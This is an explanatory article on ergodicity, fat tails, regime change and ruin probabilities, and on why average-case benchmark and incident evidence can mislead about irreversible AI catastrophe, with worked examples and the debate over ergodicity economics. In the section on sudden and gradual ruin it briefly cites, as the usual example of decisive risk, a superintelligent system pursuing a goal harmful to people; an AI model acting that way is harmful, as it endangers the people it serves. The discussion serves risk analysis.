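# Non-ergodicity, fat tails and regime change: why average-case evidence can mislead about AI catastrophe

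## What are ergodicity, fat tails and regimes?

Ergodicity, fat tails and regimes are ideas from physics, statistics and economics that help explain when an average can predict what will happen. Averages are often a good guide. For example, an insurer who knows the average cost of a cracked windscreen knows most of what matters about insuring windscreens. Averages are much less useful for losses that compound, cannot be undone or have not happened yet. Many researchers fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause such a loss, and most of their evidence about AI systems consists of averages.

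In the Conversations with Tyler podcast episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether he would take a bet with a 51% chance of getting a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. One round leaves an average of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths, a gain of 2%, and ten rounds leave an average of about 1.22. But the chance that anything remains after ten rounds is about 0.12%, or 1 in 840. The average stays high only because winning all ten rounds leaves 1,024 Earths. After twenty rounds, the average is higher again, but the chance of survival is about 1 in 700,000.

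Bankman-Fried accepted the bet with some caveats. When Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence, he answered: "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." (In the St. Petersburg paradox, which Nicolas Bernoulli devised in 1713, a gamble has an infinite average payout, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play it.) Both men had the arithmetic right, but Cowen was describing what happens in nearly every history of the game, while Bankman-Fried was describing the average over all of them.

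### Expected value, time average and ruin

The expected value of a gamble is the average over all its possible outcomes at one time, each weighted by its probability. For one throw of a fair die it is 3.5. The time average is the average along one history as that history gets longer. If somebody keeps throwing the die, the running mean also settles at 3.5. A quantity is ergodic if its expected value and time average are equal. The London Mathematical Laboratory's website *Ergodicity Economics* and the physicist Ole Peters both use this definition.

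The die is ergodic because earlier throws don't affect later ones. Wealth usually isn't, because gains and losses multiply. Some repeated coin-toss bets raise the average wealth of a crowd of players every round while almost every player goes broke. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, interprets the expected value of a non-ergodic quantity physically, as the result of many players pooling and sharing their winnings. A thousand planets could in principle do that, but a single planet has only its own outcome.

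Cowen's game also contains an absorbing state, which nobody can leave after entering it. Bankruptcy is the usual example, though extinction fits the definition better. Ruin means entering an absorbing state that ends all later gains. Whether a state is absorbing depends on whose history we consider. A plane crash is final for the people on board but not for aviation, and bankruptcy can permanently close a company without preventing its founder from starting another.

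The hazard rate is the probability of ruin in a period, given survival until then. In Cowen's game it is 49% a round, but far smaller rates also make ruin nearly certain if they persist. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give the example of a one-in-ten-thousand risk, which sounds reasonable if taken once. If it is taken 10,000 times, the chance of ruin is about 63%, and after 50,000 times it is over 99%. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, but this follows only if the hazard rate doesn't fall fast enough. If the rate starts at 1% a year and halves every year, the chance of ruin over all future time stays just under 2%. The long-run risk therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can bring the rate down, and how quickly.

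Expected utility averages how much somebody values each outcome, rather than the outcomes themselves. Daniel Bernoulli proposed it in 1738, guessing that the value of an extra dollar falls roughly in inverse proportion to the dollars a person already has. Suppose a person with $100,000 is offered a bet with an even chance of gaining $60,000 or losing $50,000. The bet has an expected value of $5,000, but on Bernoulli's rule it is about as attractive as a certain loss of $10,600, so the person should refuse. Bankman-Fried, by contrast, valued two Earths exactly twice as much as one, and for someone with those values expected value and expected utility are equivalent.

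### Fat tails

A distribution has a fat tail if extreme events are common enough to dominate its totals and averages. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, gives an example in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). If two people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000. An extreme total usually comes from two unusual people when the tail is thin, as with height, and from only one when it is fat, as with wealth.

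A fat-tailed process is mostly quiet. Under the bell curve, 68% of observations fall within one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the mean. Taleb puts the share at 75% to 95% for fat-tailed data such as financial returns. Ordinary days are calmer than they would be under a bell curve, and the rare bad day is much worse.

The tail exponent measures how fast the probability of larger events falls. With an exponent of 2, an event twice as large is a quarter as likely, and with an exponent of 1 it is half as likely. A lower exponent means a fatter tail, and at 1 or below the mean is infinite. Even at exponents well above 1, sample averages take a long time to settle. Taleb calculates how many observations it takes to pin down the mean as well as 30 observations do for a bell curve. For a symmetric distribution, he gets 567 at an exponent of 1.5, about 575,000 at 1.25, and about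 six trillion at 1.125. The last exponent is close to the one behind the familiar pattern of 20% of people owning 80% of the land.

### Regimes

A regime is a period in which the process producing the data keeps the same statistical behaviour. The standard example in economics is the business cycle. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) reports that US output grew at an average annual rate of 4.5% in the quarters that the National Bureau of Economic Research classes as expansions. Of those quarters, 95% were followed by another quarter of expansion, which implies that a typical expansion lasts about five years. An analyst who started collecting data at the beginning of an expansion could easily have twenty quarters of expansion and no data on recessions.

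Not everyone accepts that a recession is a separate regime. It could be a string of unusually bad shocks within one unchanging process, with economists drawing the boundary afterwards. Hamilton thinks different forces take over. He points out that a two-regime model fitted to growth figures alone produces nearly the same estimates as one that uses the official recession dates, and that it has since tracked the Bureau's dates well in real time. That is decent evidence for a pattern that has recurred many times, but nobody can fit a model this way to a regime that has never occurred.

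The three ideas overlap. Ang and Timmermann (2011) report in *Regime Changes and Financial Markets* that average returns, volatility and correlations often differ from one market regime to another, and that switching between regimes can reproduce the fat tails in financial data. So a long record that mixes calm and turbulent periods can look fat-tailed even if no single period does. Regimes also affect whether a process is ergodic. In Hamilton's model, the economy always comes back from recession, so it has a stable long-run average. If a shift can be permanent, as he notes, the process is no longer ergodic, because it can enter a regime it never leaves, called an absorbing state.

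### Four errors

"The average misleads" can mean at least four things.

1. The average runs over the wrong dimension. Cowen's game gains 2% per round, but someone who means to play a hundred rounds faces a question about whole histories. Nothing is wrong with the data here, since the player knows the odds exactly.
2. The sample contains no rare large events, because it is too short to have caught one. Taleb mentions, on the strength of a colleague's figures, that investment funds with impeccable records were the likelier ones to collapse in 2008 and 2009.
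3. The data come from a regime that has ended. American economic statistics were so stable from the 1980s that economists named the period the Great Moderation. Taleb and colleagues argue that financial firms were becoming more dependent on one another all the while, and that people who relied on the calm figures were unprepared for 2008.
4. Only some cases get into the record. Many accidents and near misses go unreported, and ruin leaves nobody to report it. A historian living ten rounds into Cowen's game would find ten wins out of ten, whatever the true odds.

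A remedy for one of these problems does not cure the others, and some remedies conflict. A suspected regime change is a reason to give old data less weight, but the smaller sample that remains is less likely to include a rare large event. Estimating the risk of rare events calls for the longest record available, including data from old regimes. Compulsory reporting would bring in the missing accidents but do nothing about histories that ended. Averaging over time instead of over outcomes deals with repeated play, but it still needs probabilities as an input, and if those came from a lucky sample, the answer will be wrong in the same way as before.

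### What makes a catastrophe irreversible

A catastrophe is harm so large that society could not recover, or could recover only over generations. Only the first outcome is an absorbing state, so an estimate of the risk needs both the probability that a catastrophe happens and the probability that society could not recover from it.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, split the probability of extinction from a given risk into a product of three factors, p = c × g × e. The first, c, is the probability that prevention fails and a catastrophe begins. If one begins, g is the probability that the response fails and the catastrophe becomes global. If it becomes global, e is the probability that it ends in extinction, either by killing everyone or by preventing a long-term recovery. (Their "global catastrophe" is nearer than their "catastrophe" to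 the sense defined above.) If c and g were each 10% and e were 1%, p would be 1 in 10,000. Halving any factor halves p, so it can be worth working on recovery even where prevention looks hopeless. The last factor is the hardest to estimate, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat it as an open question how likely a collapsed civilisation would be never to rebuild.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI, between the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and the probability of avoiding a permanent outcome after such a catastrophe. It lists three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which survivors can never rebuild, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but permanently lose any real influence over civilisation's direction.

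Permanent disempowerment could come about gradually, as people delegate more and more decisions, so a full estimate needs an extra term for permanent losses that occur without a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish long-lasting losses from irreversible ones. A society might stay diminished for centuries and still be able to recover, and failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. This sets a high bar for arguments about AI risk, because evidence that AI could do enormous damage supports the probability of a catastrophe but has little bearing on the probability that it would be irreversible.

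### Average-case evidence about AI

Average-case evidence about AI is any figure that summarises performance or harm over many cases, weighting each case about equally. The main kinds are scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), failure rates in safety tests, and counts of past incidents. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, contrasts it with worst-case evidence, which puts a limit on how likely and how bad the worst outcomes are, usually by having people try hard to cause them. Navaie observes that a 99.9% success rate would count as excellent in most of AI research, while a safety claim depends on the remaining 0.1%. Over a million uses, that is about a thousand failures, and the success rate is the same whether all of them are minor or one is a disaster.

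Benchmark scores have other weaknesses. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "distributional concealment" for a good average that hides consistent failure for novices, for minority groups or in settings outside the test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many models may have trained on the benchmark questions, and laboratory tests often overestimate how useful systems are in practice. These problems make systems look more capable than they are, rather than hiding a danger. But results also depend heavily on which examples and prompts are used, which makes it hard to show with confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous.

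A failure rate in a safety test is an average per attempt, so, as with the 2% in Cowen's game, we also need to ask what happens over all the attempts together. Incident counts, such as the totals in public databases of AI failures, have a different limitation, because a chatbot's false answer and a fatal accident can count equally. Taleb illustrates this with aeroplane crashes. Regulators can sensibly count ordinary crashes and try to reduce the number, but if a single crash could kill everyone who had ever flown, the count would be nearly useless and only the size of the event would matter.

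Average-case evidence is still useful. Even Taleb and colleagues, who are strong critics of it, accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis from past data where harm is local and people can recover from it, and many AI errors are like that. Worst-case evidence is also scarcer, apparently even among people who study safety. In a pilot survey of ten papers on alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended), Navaie found worst-case or adversarial results in four and independent verification in none, though ten papers classified by one person can't support a precise figure.

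American aviation regulators aim to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight-hours, which is a hazard rate. Navaie declines to propose an equivalent for AI alignment, arguing that the field lacks the accident statistics, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that make the aviation figure meaningful.

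## When does the expected value differ from what happens over time?

Either compounding or an absorbing state can make the expected value differ from the time average. Ole Peters's coin toss is the standard example of compounding without an absorbing state, because no player's wealth ever reaches exactly zero.

### The coin toss

A player repeatedly bets everything on a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so expected wealth grows 5% a toss. After 100 tosses, expected wealth is 1.05^100, or about 131, times the starting stake.

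A player who gets as many heads as tails loses 10% every two tosses, or about 5% a toss, because one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 in either order. After 100 tosses the player has 0.9^50, or about 0.005, of the stake, which is also the median result. Someone who started with $1,000 typically has about $5 left, while the expected value is about $131,000.

A player needs at least 56 heads in 100 tosses to come out ahead, which happens about 14% of the time. Over 1,000 tosses, the chance of coming out ahead is about 1 in 7,000. The average keeps rising because the few winners win so much. More than half of the expected value of 131 comes from histories with 71 or more heads, and only about 1 history in 62,000 has that many. A simulation of 10,000 players would probably contain none of them, so its average would probably fall well short of the expected value.

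### The growth rate is the average of the logarithm

The 5% loss follows from a short calculation. Call the multiplier in each round r. After T rounds, wealth is

W(T) = W(0) × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so

ln W(T) = ln W(0) + ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln r_T

The growth rate per round is the total change in the logarithm divided by T, which is the average of the T values of ln r. Because the draws are independent, the law of large numbers implies that this average approaches the expected value of ln r as T grows. For the coin toss, the expected value is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = ½ (0.405 − 0.511) = −0.053, a loss of 5.1% per toss.

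The expected value of wealth grows at a different rate, ln 1.05 = +0.049, which is the logarithm of an average. The growth rate along a single history is instead an average of logarithms. This is never larger than the logarithm of the average, and the two are equal only if r never varies. Fluctuations therefore always reduce growth along a single history, even if they don't change the expected value.

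When fluctuations are modest, the growth rate along one history is lower than the growth rate of the expected value by about half the variance. Peters and Klein (2013) derive this in *Ergodicity Breaking in Geometric Brownian Motion* for the continuous version of the coin toss, a common model of share prices. If the expected value grows at a rate μ and the variance is σ², the growth rate along one history is μ − σ²/2. With their example values of μ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.2, which nearly match the coin toss, this rate is −0.05.

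Players can avoid ruin by pooling their wealth if enough of them share throughout the game. If two players split their combined wealth equally after every toss, their growth rate is about −0.2% a toss. With three players it is +1.6%, so they grow richer on a bet that would ruin each of them alone. Sharing only at the end doesn't prevent the decline. Peters and Klein prove that the average of any finite number of separate histories eventually shrinks at the same rate as a single one. In their simulations, a single history typically differed from the expected value by the size of the original stake after about 9 units of time (a unit is roughly a toss), and the average of 1,000 histories did so after about 36. Each doubling of the group adds about the same amount of time, so only an enormous group could postpone this drift for long.

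Pooling also relies on the players betting on separate tosses. If all three bet on the same toss, they win or lose together, and sharing changes nothing.

### The ergodicity transformation

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) gives a general method for finding the quantity whose average does predict a single history. It starts from the observation that a list of outcomes and probabilities doesn't fully describe a gamble, because we also need to know how the gamble repeats.

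Suppose a player starts with $1 and each toss adds 50 cents or takes away 40 cents, whatever the player's wealth at the time. The first round is the same as in the coin toss above. But over 100 tosses, if the player can go into debt along the way, the chance of coming out ahead is 86% instead of 14%. The typical gain is 5 cents a toss, the same as the expected value.

Wealth itself is non-ergodic in both versions of the gamble. The method is to find a function of wealth, called an ergodicity transformation, whose change per round has the same distribution every time, independently of earlier rounds. When the gamble adds or subtracts fixed amounts, that function is wealth itself, which always changes by +50 or −40 cents. When the gamble multiplies wealth, the dollar change depends on how much the player has, but the logarithm of wealth always changes by +0.405 or −0.511. Changes in the transformed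 quantity are ergodic, so maximising the expected value of those changes also gives the player the best long-run result.

Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that decision theory doesn't need utility functions here, which many economists dispute. The arithmetic is the same whoever is right, but it applies only if the game continues. Peters and Gell-Mann say their method gives little insight into true one-off gambles, though they think these are rare because nearly any gamble affects what someone can do afterwards.

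A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* points out that anyone can restate a finite run of tosses as one bet. Two rounds of the coin toss amount to a 25% chance of gaining 125%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of losing 64%. So repetition alone doesn't create the problem. The restated bet still has a positive expected value, 10.25%, and someone still has to decide whether expected value is the right thing to maximise.

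### Training a machine on the coin toss

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The textbook objective is the expected value of the total reward. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested how an agent trained on this objective plays the coin toss.

Suppose an agent chooses what fraction F of its wealth to bet on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% of the stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. Peters (2012), in *Time for a Change*, explains that betting too little wastes a favourable bet, while betting too much causes losses that limit later bets. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by (1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F². This is above 1 only if F is below one half, and it is largest at F = 0.25, where wealth grows about 0.6% a toss over time. Choosing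 F to maximise this long-run growth is called the Kelly criterion. But expected wealth always rises with F, so an agent that maximised it would bet everything every time.

Baumann and colleagues trained a popular algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on 100,000 games with its standard settings. They then ran the trained agent 100 times for 1,000 tosses, starting with 100 units of wealth. They repeated this with agents rewarded for changes in transformed wealth.

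| Reward used in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The standard agent typically ended in ruin. Its median result was about what a constant bet of 69% would produce, well above the 50% at which growth stops. Betting everything would have left a median many orders of magnitude lower, so the agent hadn't learned to do that.

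The agent trained to maximise the expected value also had a lower mean than the logarithmic agent. Baumann and colleagues explain this by sample size. The algorithm learned to value risky bets from a few enormous wins in 100,000 training games, but 100 test games were too few to include such a win. When they ran the same agent a million times, its mean rose to about 48,000, above the logarithmic agent's 15,883. Training on the expected value therefore worked roughly as designed, but the typical game still ended in ruin.

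The agents trained on transformed rewards were far from perfect. A constant bet of 25% would give a median of about 50,000, and Baumann and colleagues report that the agents sometimes got stuck betting nothing. The exact numbers vary between training runs, but transformed rewards consistently did better than untransformed ones.

The learned transformation matters most in practice, because a designer rarely knows the rules of the environment in advance. The algorithm uses one run of the game to estimate how the size of the fluctuations depends on current wealth, then rescales wealth so that the fluctuations are the same size at every level. In the coin toss, the result behaves like the logarithm. Baumann and colleagues also tested the approach on two standard control problems, changing the physical dimensions between training and testing. The agent using the transformation was slightly better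 at balancing a pole. When the task was to reach for a target with a jointed arm, only that agent coped with a longer arm.

A second fix, from *Beyond expected value* (Sheng and Baumann, 2025), adds an estimate of the growth rate to the usual objective, with an adjustable weight on each. A third makes the agent face the same choice many times within one training game, carrying its wealth forward, so that it experiences the compounding directly. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) reviews all three fixes and reports that researchers have applied them only to fairly simple environments.

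The theory behind Sheng and Baumann's method also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Its guarantees therefore don't cover absorbing states, which the agent can never leave and which matter most for catastrophe.

### Surviving year after year

The coin toss would have an absorbing state if the casino turned away anyone whose wealth had fallen below 1% of their original stake. A typical player would reach that point after about 90 tosses and could never win the money back.

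With an absorbing state, the central quantity is the probability of not having entered it yet. This is a product of yearly survival probabilities:

S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_n)

where h₁ is the hazard rate in year 1, h₂ the hazard rate in year 2, and so on. A constant hazard rate of 1% a year leaves a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of surviving a century. After 500 years it is 0.7%. For small hazard rates, the logarithm of S(n) is close to minus the sum of the hazard rates, so the chance of surviving indefinitely stays above zero only if that sum is finite. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, derives this condition for anything that can survive or fail permanently, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the same condition for human civilisation.

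A falling hazard rate isn't enough by itself. In each row of the table below, the hazard rate is 1% in the first year, and only the speed of the decline differs.

| Hazard rate in year n | Survive 100 years | Survive 10,000 years | Survive 1 million years | Survive indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (constant) | 37% | about 0 | about 0 | 0 |
| 1% ÷ √n | 83% | 14% | about 1 in 480 million | 0 |
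| 1% ÷ n | 95% | 91% | 87% | 0 |
| 1% ÷ n² | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

If the hazard rate in year n is 1% ÷ n², it is 1% in the first year, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. The hazard rates add up to 1.64% over all future time, so most of the danger falls in the first few years. If the rate is 1% ÷ n, the sum grows without limit and ruin is eventually certain, but it takes about 10^30 years for the chance of survival to fall to one half. Whether the sum is finite determines whether ruin is certain over infinite time. For any actual planning horizon, the sum up to that horizon matters more.

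Eubanks's simplest way to make hazard rates fall this fast is to make copies. Suppose each copy of some data has an even chance of failing in any year. If the owner adds one copy a year, stores each independently and replaces any that fail, the data have a 28.9% chance of lasting forever. But if there is any constant yearly chance that something, such as a large comet, will destroy all the copies at once, the chance of lasting forever falls back to zero. People who all live on one planet have the same problem with any danger that threatens the whole planet.

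Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard rate could rise with technology at first and fall later as societies grow richer, because richer societies give up less by spending more on safety and have more to lose. They also argue that stopping technological progress would be fatal in the long run if some risk already exists, because a world frozen at today's level of technology would have a constant positive hazard rate. In their simplest model, where the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, faster progress can only help, since it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level.

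They also construct a case where the opposite holds. Suppose safety measures improve over time at a pace that doesn't depend on technology, and multiply the hazard rate by 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology multiplies the hazard rate by the square root of 1 + t, the hazard rate summed over all time is finite and civilisation may survive. If faster progress multiplies it by (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The result therefore depends on whether safety measures improve faster when technology does. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

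These results describe what would happen if the hazard rate behaved in a certain way, but don't show that it does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted the idea of a temporary dangerous period without defending it strongly. Their own defence assumes that somebody chooses safety policy well.

### Sudden and gradual ruin

So far the hazard rate has depended only on the year. It could also depend on how much damage remains from earlier years. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of AI risk based on this possibility.

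A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The usual example is a superintelligent system that pursues a goal harmful to people. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until it collapses after an event that a healthier society would have withstood. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are each minor but may have an irreversible combined effect.

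Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, and attackers use networks of hijacked household devices to target power grids. Mass surveillance has spread to democracies. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People usually class these harms as social or ethical problems, separate from existential risk. Kasirzadeh argues that they interact. For example, loss of trust makes economic shocks harder to manage, and those shocks further reduce trust.

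Suppose the hazard rate is 0.01% in the first year and accumulated damage raises it by 10% a year. The chance of surviving the first 20 years is 99.4%. Someone who averaged the hazard rate over those years would get about 0.03% a year and forecast a 98% chance of surviving 75 years. That average is accurate for the first 20 years, but the hazard rate keeps rising afterward, so the true chance of surviving 75 years is about 27%.

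The numbers in that example are invented, and Kasirzadeh offers none. The paper describes a mechanism and leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work. It also allows for partial recoveries. If societies repair the damage from one disruption before the next arrives, the hazard rate doesn't climb and the small harms stay small. Many societies have recovered from wars, depressions and epidemics, which is some evidence for repair, though the scenario involves several kinds of damage at once.

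In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses this distinction to argue that one philosophical model of how humanity might survive AI must be more complicated to cover the other ways a threat could arise.

### The delivery robot

The robot example in Baumann and colleagues' 2026 paper shows how an average can mislead when one option can lead to an absorbing state. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and goes through a crowd, where the robot has a 1% chance of being destroyed on each trip. The safe route takes 20 steps. A direct trip averages about 89 points (0.99 × 90) and a safe trip 80, so the direct route has the higher expected value per trip. But a robot that always takes it has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and will almost surely be destroyed eventually,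 whereas a robot on the safe route can keep working indefinitely.

It is tempting to conclude that expected value gives the wrong answer here, but it gives the right answer if we apply it to the whole series of trips. A robot only earns points on its 50th trip if it survived the first 49. The expected total from n direct trips is therefore

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^n) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^n)

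The safe route earns 80n points after n trips. The direct route's average total is slightly higher after 22 trips, at 1,767 points against 1,760, but slightly lower after 23, at 1,839 against 1,840. After 1,000 trips the safe route has earned 80,000 points, while the direct route's average total can never exceed 8,910. The mistake was to average over single trips, as though each trip used a new robot.

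The route that maximizes summed expected value depends on how many trips the robot has left. A destroyed robot loses all its remaining trips, so the risk matters less when fewer remain. Going direct gains 9.1 points, which justifies a 1% chance of destruction only if the remaining trips are worth less than 910 points. A robot with exactly 100 deliveries to make should take the safe route for the first 89 and the direct route for the last 11.

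The same threshold applies to a company that can replace its robots. If a new robot costs less than 910 points, the company should always use the direct route.

### When gains compound

Safety gives the higher expected total here because the robot earns the same amount on each trip, so a robot that survives twice as long earns about twice as much. If gains compound instead, the survivors of a risky strategy can become so rich that they outweigh everyone who was ruined when the expected value is calculated.

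Suppose a civilisation can grow 2% a year with no risk of being destroyed, or 4% a year with a 1% chance of being destroyed each year. The risky option multiplies expected value by 0.99 × 1.04 = 1.0296 a year, and the safe option by 1.02, so the risky option has the higher expected value in every year and in total. After a century, its expected value is about 18 times the starting level, against 7 for the safe option, but the civilisation has only a 37% chance of still existing. After 500 years, the risky option's expected value is about 108 times that of the safe option, and the chance of survival is 0.7%.

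In general, the risky option has the higher expected value whenever its (1 + growth) × (1 − hazard) is larger than the safe option's. For small rates, this means whenever its extra growth exceeds its extra hazard. Cowen's double-or-nothing game is an extreme case, where the doubling narrowly outweighs the 49% hazard. Adding up value over the whole future, which corrected the error about the robot, doesn't change this, and the risky option's advantage in expected value grows with the horizon.

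One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post argues that this isn't a mistake for someone who, like Bankman-Fried, is neutral about risk, and that anyone who dislikes the conclusion shouldn't be neutral about risk. Maximising the growth rate leads to the opposite conclusion, which is equally extreme. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if ruin means losing everything, any constant hazard rate makes the growth rate minus infinity. A person who maximised it would refuse a one-in-a-billion yearly risk of ruin, however much growth they were offered in exchange.

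## Does ergodicity economics overturn expected utility theory?

Expected utility theory can avoid both extremes, because it lets people decide how much better or worse each outcome is. Ole Peters and his collaborators think the theory is mistaken. Their alternative, ergodicity economics, models people as maximising the rate at which their wealth grows over time.

### The charge against economics

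In his 2019 article in *Nature Physics*, Peters wrote that expected utility theory and its descendants "make an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". Because a person lives through only one of the possible outcomes, Peters accepts an expected value only when many people actually pool their winnings or when the quantity is ergodic.

Economists usually say people refuse favourable bets because they dislike risk, some more than others. Peters wrote that "perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are," and he thinks much of this apparent dislike is a sensible response to compounding.

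In the newest version of the argument, *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2026) prove that almost any smooth utility function is the right one for maximising growth if wealth evolves in a matching way. Linear utility (valuing every dollar equally) and logarithmic utility suit the additive and multiplicative versions of the coin toss. The square-root function that Gabriel Cramer proposed in 1728 falls in between, and suits cases where fluctuations grow with the square root of wealth. People should therefore change utility functions when the way their wealth evolves changes, and experiments can test this prediction.

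Peters and Adamou say that if the utility function doesn't match the circumstances, "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". Their example is a person with linear utility who keeps accepting the multiplicative coin toss. The person's expected utility rises, but their actual utility almost surely dwindles.

### What expected utility assumes

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about time at all. It ranks probability distributions. If an option yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its score is

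p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + … + pₙU(xₙ)

where U is the person's utility function. The choice can be a single decision that one person makes once. Nobody has to receive the average, any more than a die has to land on 3.5. Imagining outcomes that won't happen is part of every decision under uncertainty, and it doesn't require a belief in parallel universes.

The reason for weighting by probability comes from a 1944 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If someone's preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, then there is a utility function for which that person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The conditions don't require any gamble to be repeated. Utility here summarizes the person's preferences.

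This greatly weakens the slogan about utility maximisers. A person with linear utility who keeps accepting the coin toss can know in advance that they will almost surely end up poor. They accept because they place that much value on a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. Bankman-Fried's answer to Cowen expressed this kind of preference. We can think the preference is terrible without thinking it rests on a mistake about averages.

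Doctor and colleagues seem to be right on the historical charge. Peters's own theory, rather than expected utility theory, needs ergodicity, because it computes a long-run growth rate from an expected value. But the delivery robot example shows a real error close to the one he describes. Someone who judges a repeated choice by the average for a single round has ranked the wrong distribution.

Doctor and colleagues also object that people care about spending during their lives, not only about final wealth, and want more money in some years than others, for instance while raising children. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, challenges proponents of growth maximisation to solve a problem of this kind. An investor lives for three periods (youth, middle age and retirement), earns an income in each, and must choose how much to spend and how to invest the rest. Toda says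 any first-year doctoral student in economics could set this problem up, but growth maximisation still had no solution twelve years after Peters's first paper on the subject. Peters and Adamou's 2026 model still leaves out spending and tracks only wealth.

### Growth and logarithmic utility

Toda compares the two approaches on a simpler problem that both can solve. An investor keeps a fraction θ of their wealth in a risky asset, with expected return μ and variance σ², and the rest in a safe asset with return r. Over the long run, wealth grows at the rate

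r + (μ − r)θ − ½σ²θ²

The last term is the reduction in growth from fluctuations, which is half the variance, as in the coin toss. Growth is fastest at θ = (μ − r)/σ².

Economists often use utility functions of the form U(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures risk aversion. At γ = 0 every dollar counts equally, and at γ = 1 the formula gives way to the logarithm. Toda shows that an investor with this kind of utility maximises

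r + (μ − r)θ − ½γσ²θ²

and so chooses θ = (μ − r)/(γσ²). The two answers agree only when γ is 1.

Suppose the safe asset returns 2%, the risky one averages 7%, and its standard deviation is 20%, so σ² is 0.04. Growth is fastest with 125% of wealth in the risky asset, which requires borrowing. An investor with γ = 2 would hold 62.5%, and one with γ = 5 would hold 25%. The length of the investment doesn't appear in either formula, so a longer horizon doesn't lead the cautious investors to hold more of the risky asset.

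This is the core of an older criticism by the economist Paul Samuelson, which he and Robert Merton developed in 1974. Toda quotes them as saying that some writers had hoped the law of large numbers would supply "an asymptotically exact criterion for rational action". In the example above, the portfolio with the fastest growth has an 89% chance of beating the safe asset over 100 years and a 99.4% chance over 400 years. Yet an investor with γ = 2 is indifferent between the two at both horizons. As the horizon lengthens, the chance of falling short shrinks but the worst shortfalls get larger, and for this investor the two effects cancel.

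Toda concedes that this won't persuade anyone who rejects expected utility theory. The argument shows that the theory doesn't imply growth maximisation, and leaves open whether the cautious investor is sensible. But if that investor is making a mistake, Peters needs to say what it is, and it isn't enough to say "you would probably have ended up ahead".

Over a limited time, ranking options by which is likelier to end up ahead can produce a cycle. Suppose option A pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Peters and Adamou avoid such cycles by requiring the chance of being ahead to approach certainty as time passes, so their criterion does not directly apply to any particular deadline.

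### The exchange in Econ Journal Watch

In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) call ergodicity economics traditional growth optimisation "with a new metaphysical justification". They argue that growth maximisation is always incompatible with expected utility theory, and that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology.

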